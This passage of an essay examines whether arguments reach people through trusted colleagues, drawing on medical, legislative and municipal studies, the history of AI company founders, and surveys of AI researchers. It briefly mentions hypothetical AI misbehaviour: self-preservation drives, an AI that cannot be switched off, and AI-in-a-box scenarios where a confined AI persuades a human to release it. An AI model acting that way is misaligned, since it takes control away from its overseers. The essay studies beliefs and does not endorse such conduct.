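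Deciding whether to prescribe tetracycline was also easy. The drug closely resembled ones doctors already used and had fewer side effects, and doctors could soon see whether it worked. Nobody can test an argument about catastrophic AI risk this way, so someone weighing one has more reason to ask what a knowledgeable colleague thinks.

A later study, *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011), had the data that Coleman's team lacked. It tracked doctors' adoption of another prescription drug, along with their discussions, their patient referrals and the sales calls they received. Adoption still spread from doctor to doctor even after the study accounted for marketing, and doctors who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence than those who had only tried it. So the reanalysis undermines the most famous evidence that doctors follow each other,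 but it does not show that they never do.

(The original study began as market research. Pfizer, one of Lederle's competitors, wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Coleman later admitted of the four cities, "I never saw the communities.")

### Trials with respected doctors

In *Local opinion leaders*, Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 randomised trials of whether recruiting opinion leaders, meaning respected colleagues, improves what health professionals do. They did the review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Researchers usually found the leaders by asking health professionals whom they looked to, much as Merton had done in Rovere. The leaders then promoted practices already supported by good evidence, for example through informal teaching or visits to colleagues.

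The main estimate comes from eighteen trials. The median improvement in how often professionals followed the recommended practice was 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points. If doctors had been giving a recommended drug to 50 of every 100 suitable patients, the median improvement would raise that number to about 61.

Some of these trials combined the leaders with other measures, so the narrower comparisons are more useful for judging what the leaders themselves contributed:

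- Leaders alone, compared with doing nothing, improved practice by a median of about 9 points, with the middle half of results running from slightly below zero to 15.
- Adding leaders to a programme that both groups received improved practice by a median of about 7 points, with a range for the middle half from slightly below zero to 19.

Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate because most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. They could not tell whether patients ended up healthier.

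This is probably the best evidence that an advocate can win over a few trusted people and have them influence others. But most trials described the leaders' work so poorly that Flodgren and colleagues could not determine which methods were effective. A respected surgeon who visits colleagues gives them her time, a reminder and a chance to ask questions, as well as her endorsement. A stranger offering the same help might have achieved part of the effect. The leaders also promoted established practice, whereas experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

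### Legislators and their officemates

Legislators consider thousands of proposals each session and can't study most of them. Political scientists have long thought that legislators cope through cue-taking, which means following the position of a trusted, like-minded colleague who knows the subject, perhaps from sitting on the relevant committee. John Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973) and Donald Matthews and James Stimson's *Yeas and Nays* (1975) based this view largely on interviews with members of the US House of Representatives.

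Like-minded colleagues would often vote the same way without talking, which makes influence hard to detect. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, addressed this problem by studying members who joined a new committee mid-term. According to an interview feature from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, their usual cosponsors then began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. The cosponsors were already allies, so general similarity can't easily explain the change. They seem to have followed a colleague more once that colleague had become better informed.

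Adam Zelizer tested cue-taking more directly, with two experiments in an unnamed Southern state legislature. Most legislators there shared an office suite with one or two others, according to his *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019). They largely chose their officemates, who tended to be friends from the same party and from similar districts. He worked with a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest, and randomly chose which legislators would receive staff research on which bills. The research covered technical matters such as a bill's cost. He then checked who publicly supported each bill by cosponsoring it.

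Chance decided which legislators got the research, so friends' similar views can't explain the results. Zelizer estimated that the effect on officemates was 80 percent as large as the effect on the legislators who got the research.

The timing also fits cue-taking. The session lasted about fourteen weeks, and legislators received the research between weeks five and eight. Those who received it began to sponsor more bills around week eight or nine, and their officemates began to do so around week ten or twelve. Zelizer thinks the officemates copied what they saw their colleagues do, though he could not observe whether they had discussed the bills.

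The eight-in-ten figure is uncertain. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) gives pooled estimates that research raised a legislator's own rate of cosponsorship by 5.3 percentage points and an officemate's by 3.6. The standard errors were 1.9 and 1.7, so the true ratio between the two effects could be very different. In the first experiment alone, the effect on officemates who got no research themselves was zero. But cosponsorship rose by 10.5 points when a legislator and an officemate both had the research, compared with 4.3 points when only the legislator had it. This suggests that a colleague's support can strengthen a case a legislator has already heard, even if it has little effect on its own. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* likewise concludes that colleagues' cues on average complement policy information from other sources instead of replacing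 it.

The second experiment also compared briefings from a member of the caucus staff with briefings from an advocate. In the simplest analysis, the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 16.7 points and the advocate's by 1.4. When Zelizer accounted for differences between bills and between legislators, the staffer's effect fell to 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.7, and the advocate's to 0.7 points, with a similar standard error. The staffer may well have been more persuasive, but the adjusted estimates are too imprecise to show it.

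The bills all concerned veterans' affairs, a popular subject with bipartisan support, and cosponsoring such a bill carries little risk. Nearly all the bills that reached a vote passed unanimously. A legislator who follows a friend on veterans' benefits might be more careful about following her on a bill that AI companies are fighting.

### Mayors who heard the research directly

Officials can also respond to research without a colleague's lead. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with Brazilian local governments to measure how much research influences officials directly.

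In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the results of an evaluation from another place. Officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see them. Those who saw the results moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's finding. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

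The second experiment measured policy and involved 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in late 2016. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. An instructor explained that several randomised trials had found that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such letters.

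About 32 percent of municipalities in the comparison group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because mayors who choose to attend may be unusually interested in taxes. They then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who stayed away. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 20 points.

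This is good evidence for the direct route, in which an idea reaches its audience from the source with no trusted person in between, but the route wasn't completely direct. The National Confederation of Municipalities, to which the mayors' governments belonged, hosted the session, and the invitation also mentioned Columbia and Harvard. Hjort and colleagues call the confederation a trusted partner and note that mayors might respond differently to other sources. The experiment therefore shows that a mayor can act on research without a fellow mayor's recommendation, but not what a mayor would do if an unknown researcher emailed the same findings.

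The information also seems to have spread in a second step inside the municipalities, from mayors to their staff, possibly helped by the printed summary. Tax officials whose mayors had attended later gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters worked, though the officials themselves had not been invited. For advocates who see staff as the way to reach a politician, this suggests that ideas can also travel from the politician to the staff.

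Like the veterans' bills, reminder letters were easy to accept because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and most mayors want more revenue. It is much harder to persuade a politician to restrict a profitable industry because of a danger that has not yet materialised, no matter who asks.

### Experts who share a cause

Governments also take advice from whole networks of experts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called such a network an epistemic community if its members are recognised experts on a subject and share:

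- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy project.

Haas argued that these communities gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what its interests are, so it asks experts to interpret the situation. If the experts then get positions in ministries and international bodies, their views can become part of how those institutions work. These experts do all three jobs of an intermediary, but unlike the intermediaries in the two-step flow, they often produce the ideas they bring to government.

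Nuclear arms control is a well-known example that resembles AI risk. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one might start or how to prevent it. According to *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), their expectations depended on theories and models that an American community of experts had developed, and this community played a key role in making arms control an international practice. One of its successes was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles. The reasoning, which was far from obvious, was that if one side can shoot down missiles, the other may build more of them and may also fear that its opponent could attack without suffering much retaliation.

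Adler describes the experts as several factions that disagreed on some things but shared some common ground against their rivals. That is encouraging for AI safety, whose supporters also disagree with each other a great deal.

Case studies like this can't establish how much the experts mattered. Both governments also had financial and military reasons to limit missile defences, and might have reached an agreement without them. Haas accepted that the distribution of power strongly limits what such communities can achieve. One article in his special issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most research has looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers who choose cases because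 experts seemed influential will tend to overestimate how much influence experts usually have.

Cross also identified conditions under which these communities are more likely to persuade governments. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, summarises them as follows:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
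3. The subject suits expert advice, because it involves technical systems and respected quantitative data, and because the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts get involved early, or at a stage when officials are settling technical details.
5. The experts are credible, and are more united and more certain than their opponents.

Belfield thought that AI researchers and their allies mostly met these conditions in 2020. But he was describing a broad group that included employees protesting against military contracts and campaigners against autonomous weapons, as well as people worried about AI safety. He also expected the group to have fewer opportunities for influence as the subject became less new and more political.

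For arguments about loss of control, the third and fifth conditions look hardest to meet. Nobody has data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and some well-known AI researchers reject the arguments. A government that gets conflicting advice from equally distinguished scientists has to decide whom to believe, and may choose the more convenient advice.

### Predictions for AI safety

The evidence mostly suggests that people first hear about new ideas directly rather than through trusted colleagues. Doctors usually heard about tetracycline from the company selling it, and the mayors learned about the trials from an instructor. If legislators and developers are similar, most of them will have first heard the AI risk argument from the media or from someone arguing for it. Staff may be an exception, since they can pick up an idea from the person they work for.

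Endorsement should matter more, especially after people have heard the argument. The medical trials suggest that it can shift behaviour by about ten percentage points, although the advice in those trials had strong evidence behind it. For a disputed claim, a trusted colleague could have less effect because the audience also trusts people who disagree, or more because the audience cannot easily check the claim. The legislative studies suggest that a senator would respond to an ally on the relevant committee, and would tend to shift some weeks after that ally takes a public position. Cue-taking would be a poor explanation if senators instead shifted as soon as a famous scientist spoke, whatever their allies thought.

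These experiments provide much less evidence about access, because the researchers had already arranged it. Zelizer worked with a caucus inside the legislature, and Hjort and colleagues worked with the mayors' own association. Neither team randomly gave some advocates an introduction and left others to ask for a meeting on their own, so the results can't show how much an introduction helps. Even with the association's help, about 62 percent of the invited mayors did not come, some because their invitations went to out-of-date addresses.

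## How did AI risk arguments reach the founders of AI companies?

Most of the founders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the argument that AI could destroy humanity before they started their companies, and some had made it publicly. Their case is a good test of the two-step flow because only a few people had written seriously about the danger by then, and a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has made some of the founders' emails public. But many of the other accounts come from people with a reputation or a court case to defend.

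The early writers who matter most here are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), he realised only in 2001 that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not necessarily be friendly. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument for AI risk its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Roughly, the argument is that an AI pursuing almost any goal could have a use for resources that people need, and it might become so capable so quickly that nobody could correct it.

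### DeepMind and its funders

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told TIME in 2023 that he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer. He said he had concluded from it that there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this forecast seriously enough to start a PhD on AI in 2003.

Kurzweil is an optimist, so his book explains Legg's forecast better than Legg's worry. By 2011 Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He doubted that anyone could make such a system safe before understanding how it would work, and he feared that wider alarm might start an arms race between companies or governments.

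Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. There is little evidence from the time that Legg persuaded Hassabis of the danger, and Hassabis had been thinking about AI since his teens. There is better evidence that Legg influenced later recruits. He often raised the risks in job interviews, at a time when many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him made her worry about her children's future. This resembles the original two-step flow, but Legg was also watching how applicants reacted, so some of the agreement inside the company may be due to whom it hired.

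DeepMind's first large investment came from Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist, whom Hassabis met in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Accounts differ on how much Yudkowsky had to do with it:

- Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to the funder.
- *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, has a longer chain, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.
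- Mallaby himself, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, did not mention Yudkowsky when he told the story. In his version, Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about bishops and knights, since Thiel had been a strong chess player, and pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day. He left with about $2 million.

These accounts are compatible, but they are all later recollections or based on them. They also describe how DeepMind gained access to Thiel rather than how ideas spread. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Thiel was already funding the conference, so he didn't need anyone there to tell him about Yudkowsky's ideas. The introduction may still have been very valuable to DeepMind. Mallaby thinks nobody else at the time was crazy enough to invest.

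Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case of someone who acted on the argument. He has said that he came across Yudkowsky's essays online in the late 2000s and then arranged to meet him. In August 2011 he passed the idea on to a physics conference in Copenhagen, telling the audience that superhuman AI could wipe people out. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post published the next day, records one listener's reaction. The blogger thought Tallinn looked like a nice guy and wished they had something intelligent to tell him, but didn't know much about the topic.

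Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, though less than people sometimes suggest. A commenter on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, who is evidently Tallinn, says his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

### Musk and *Superintelligence*

Musk seems to have heard about the danger from Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, before he read about it. The two met through Thiel, who had invested in both of them. According to Mallaby, Musk said his work was the most important in the world because people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He later tried to buy DeepMind, but Google acquired it in early 2014.

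In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to Fortune (2026), Musk told a jury in April 2026 that his concerns had crystallised in 2015, when the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said. But Musk had already expressed concern about AI publicly in 2014, so later testimony like this needs checking against records from the time. If the conversation with Page mattered, it was probably because it convinced Musk that Google could not be trusted with AI, rather than that AI was dangerous.

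The book had other influential readers. Brundage (2015), who later led policy research at OpenAI, reviewed it for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* referred readers to it for the detailed case about loss of control. Bostrom had known Yudkowsky for years and drew on his work in *Superintelligence*, so people who learned about the risk from the book got some of Yudkowsky's thinking second-hand, though in print.

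Most experts did not endorse the book. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers considered Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. One of them, Oren Etzioni, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Bostrom complained in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that many senior intellectuals hadn't heard of the recent arguments. Founders who took the argument seriously were disagreeing with most of the field's best-credentialed people.

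### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a private conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and all three founders of DeepMind came. So did Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and co-founded OpenAI later that year. An open letter published around the same time called for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk promised the institute $10 million for such research.

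Most of these people already knew the argument before the conference, so they can't have learned it there. The conference probably made the subject more respectable. Mainstream AI researchers such as Stuart Russell took part, and the letter called for research, which made it much easier to sign than a statement that AI may kill everyone. The conference also brought authors and founders together, so a founder with a question about Bostrom's argument could ask him directly.

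### Altman's posts and the plan for OpenAI

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups, when he published two blog posts about superhuman AI in early 2015. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that an AI might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal without being evil, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without hating them. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in unexpected ways.

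The second post, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces in full, shows that Altman had personal contacts in the field as well as books. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and "especially" Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Karnofsky's future wife. Altman had planned to write only about what to do, but the readers' reactions persuaded him that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

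In that second post Altman mentioned the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI tries to talk a human into releasing it. Yudkowsky had made these famous, though Altman did not name him. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a later remark by Altman that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can.) It is unclear how literally to take this, since Altman was needling Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI should not exist. Altman also credited him with making people interested in AGI, which is different from making them afraid of it, though Yudkowsky's writing could have done both.

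Altman wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, that developers follow safeguards such as working only on computers cut off from networks, and that groups doing safety research get a lot of funding. This is fairly close to what Bostrom had in mind, at least as Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, summed it up: heavy regulation, and perhaps a small set of researchers with government approval. (Goertzel, a critic of Bostrom, had once been Legg's boss.)

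A few months later Altman had a different priority. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

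Altman still had the risk argument in mind when he decided to build a lab, though he put off pushing for regulation. He and Musk had been discussing a public letter on regulation, and in June he suggested waiting to release it until the new lab had got going. Musk agreed. Altman also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November, in an email that OpenAI has also published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

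### A critique that reached the founders

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 and promised to spread the benefits of AI widely. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as saying that AI should be "freely available to everyone" and should not belong to a single entity far more powerful than any human.

Within days the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, but a small mistake would blow up half the planet. Its elites, pleased that no country could monopolise the bomb, sent instructions to every household, and within a week everyone was dead. If AI is dangerous mainly because it is hard to build safely, giving everyone the means to build it makes an accident more likely.

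The exchange that followed is probably the best-documented example of an AI risk argument reaching founders through an intermediary. On 2 January 2016, a person whose name is redacted emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing, warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger, and linked to Alexander's post. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders the same morning, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

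Sutskever understood the argument well. It concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly improves itself far beyond human level. He accepted that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

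Musk may not have learned of the argument from this email, because the sender assumed he had already seen the post. The sender's identity is unknown, so it is also impossible to say how much their standing with Musk mattered. The emails do show that Sutskever accepted the reasoning as it applied to openness, but nobody in them asked whether OpenAI should be trying to build AI at all.

### Anthropic

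Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister and several colleagues who had also left. He has since said in interviews that the group believed AI models would keep improving as companies made them bigger, but that size was not enough without work on safety. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. These recollections come from one side of the split, and some people at OpenAI would dispute that they cared less about safety.

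Amodei already knew the risk argument by 2020, since he had commented on Altman's drafts nearly six years earlier. How he first came across it is much less clear. Tallinn again provided funding, leading Anthropic's first round of $124 million.

### Direct reading or personal contact?

| Person | How the argument probably reached them | Route | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Kurzweil's book, for the forecast; the source of his worry is unclear | Direct reading | Later recollection |
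| Demis Hassabis | Conversations with Legg from 2009 | Personal intermediary, but this is a guess | Later accounts |
| Peter Thiel | Contact with Yudkowsky, whose conference he funded | Direct, from the author | Later accounts |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yudkowsky's essays, then a meeting with him | Direct reading, then the author | Later recollection; a blog post from 2011 on his views |
| Elon Musk | A conversation with Hassabis; *Superintelligence* | Both | Later account of the conversation; tweet from 2014 |
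| Sam Altman | *Superintelligence*; contacts who read his drafts | Both | His posts from 2015 |
| Dario Amodei | Unknown, but he knew it by early 2015 | Unknown | Altman's thanks in 2015 |

A simple two-step flow fits few of these cases. Legg, Tallinn and Altman all read books or essays themselves, and few if any people in the table seem to have relied on a friend's summary of an argument they had not read. Musk is the best candidate, though he later read Bostrom. Altman could be another, since his posts don't show whether he read *Superintelligence* before or after someone told him about the subject.

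In several cases, the supposed intermediary was the source of the arguments, as when Tallinn met Yudkowsky or Musk met Bostrom. Legg is harder to classify because he was a researcher with his own views on AI risk, a founder, and the person who told new employees about the risk.

Endorsement by leading scientists can't explain much here either. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, used to think his forecast was "pretty crazy". They changed their minds only in 2023, long after the three companies were founded. The founders may have relied on endorsement from people they knew, such as Altman's draft readers, but nobody seems to have recorded a founder rejecting the argument and then accepting it because a friend accepted it.

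Personal contact mattered more for access. It got DeepMind its first investor and probably helped Altman and Musk find each other useful. But Hassabis needed Thiel's money to build AI, so an introduction made through a group that worried about AI mainly helped him develop it.

### Why people who feared AI decided to build it

Altman had described AI as dangerous in his blog posts, but founding OpenAI in response also required believing that nobody could stop AI from being developed, that it mattered a great deal who developed it first, and that one's own group would handle it better than the alternatives. Altman stated the first of these beliefs in his May email. He had already written in his second post that what happened with the first superhuman AI seemed very important, and that ideal regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys.

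The importance of being first was partly Bostrom's idea, since he had argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. That is a reason to be careful, but an entrepreneur can also see it as a reason to hurry. The founders therefore didn't necessarily misunderstand what they had read, but they combined it with a view of their rivals that hadn't come from philosophers.

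OpenAI's rival was DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another founder, reasoned similarly but more hopefully. He told a magazine fact-checker in 2016 that if many agents had roughly equal capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. The same fear of concentrated power later divided the founders. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified in May 2026 that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, and that Musk had wanted control of the company's for-profit arm. Musk has since started his own AI company, xAI.

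Anthropic gives a similar reason, but with less emphasis on any one rival. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

Critics answer that every new company of this kind makes the race faster. Hassabis had hardly any competitors in 2010. In 2026 he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and was calling for regulation (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, compared the situation to one in which people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Yudkowsky and Soares now regard MIRI's part in this with "ambivalence or regret". *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, says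 that several safeguards founders designed for themselves also failed, including OpenAI's nonprofit board and a review panel for DeepMind's health work.

Much of this disagreement comes from different views of how hard it is to make AI safe. Legg told TIME there was a 70 percent chance that he and others would have solved the problem by 2028, and that it might look quite obvious in hindsight. If he is right, having careful people in the lead could decide whether the outcome is good or terrible. If the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, no company would be careful enough, and even a careful one would do harm by speeding up the race.

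Altman's compliment and MIRI's regret may both exaggerate how much influence the writers had. Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he met Yudkowsky, and Mallaby attributes Google's interest in DeepMind to Page, whose father had worked on early AI. Without the Singularity Summit, Hassabis might have found another investor a year or two later, or he might have given up. OpenAI is easier to connect to the risk argument, because Altman published his fears and then wrote to Musk about building AI in the same year. But the emails can't show whether he would have started an AI company without those fears, since he also thought AI could solve many of humanity's problems.

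## Do working AI developers get safety ideas from a few researchers?

Most AI developers can't phone the person who came up with an argument, as the founders of AI companies usually could, and there are too many developers for a few authors to meet. That makes them closer to the audience Lazarsfeld had in mind. If the two-step flow describes them, they should have heard about AI risk from a colleague who follows the subject more closely. Surveys have rarely covered this directly, but several have measured what AI researchers believe, and at least one has measured how well they know the arguments.

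### More concern than familiarity

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. About one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended.

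Few of them were developers at companies. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked in AI safety. These percentages fit a total of 86 people who gave their occupation, so probably only 14 of those worked in industry and 8 in AI safety.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement, in short | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
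| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |

(Field's summary gives the first figure as 78 percent.) The answers formed two clusters, though many people don't fit neatly into either. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe it could be switched off, to consider the risks overstated and to want AGI sooner. Those who thought of it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to try to preserve itself and to want more caution. At least a fifth of participants must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that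 people overstate the risks, since the two shares add up to 120 percent.

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, because those subgoals help with almost any goal. Bostrom's argument depends on this idea. Only 21 percent of participants knew it well or fairly well. Field's summary describes these as the people who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that another 16 percent knew a little about it. The remaining 63 percent knew at most the name.

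So concern has spread further than the arguments behind it, or at least further than the terms for them. Some participants evidently had the idea without the term, because 51 percent expected self-preservation drives but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Not knowing a term also doesn't necessarily mean a participant is poorly informed, since about four in ten were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard topic in machine learning courses.

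This pattern would make sense if researchers had adopted the concern because they trusted famous scientists, while learning very little of the reasoning behind it. But they could also have picked it up from the news, films or their own work, and Field's data don't show which.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the participants who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample worried more and knew more of the terms. The link is also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in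 that belief.

A small experiment in the same survey tested whether reading changes minds. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook;
- an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
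- a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction, for comparison.

Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change could easily be due to chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have failed to detect even an effect as large as those in the medical trials. Readers liked Russell's text best, but each author wrote something different, so it is unclear whether readers were responding to his standing or to what he wrote.

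The messenger may matter to AI researchers. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 of them in an earlier project in 2022, and according to Field, they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. That fits Katz's view that influence comes from equals, though liking a text doesn't show that it changed their minds.

### What larger surveys found

The most famous figure on AI researchers' views comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates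 Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines presented the result as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question also covered futures in which people survive and lose control.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a University College London team ran in June and July 2024. They invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, which they thought assumes that AI researchers have special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

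Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent) were all named more often. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control as a separate category, with 4 percent, so someone who feared loss of control could have been counted in either. The two categories together come to no more than about 7 percent.

O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets from the media and policymakers. It partly is, but it doesn't contradict the other surveys. All three are consistent with a researcher who worries most about fake news, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and thinks their colleagues should take that chance seriously. The results suggest that existential risk from AI is one worry among many for most researchers, which isn't what we would expect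 if a few trusted people had persuaded the field.

Researchers also tend to see large benefits. In the London survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

These surveys are old by the standards of AI. The London survey took place before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (Tech Brew, 2025). At that time, about four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development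 of frontier AI. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than not wanting to go as fast as possible, so if the samples are comparable, opinion has moved further than these two numbers suggest.

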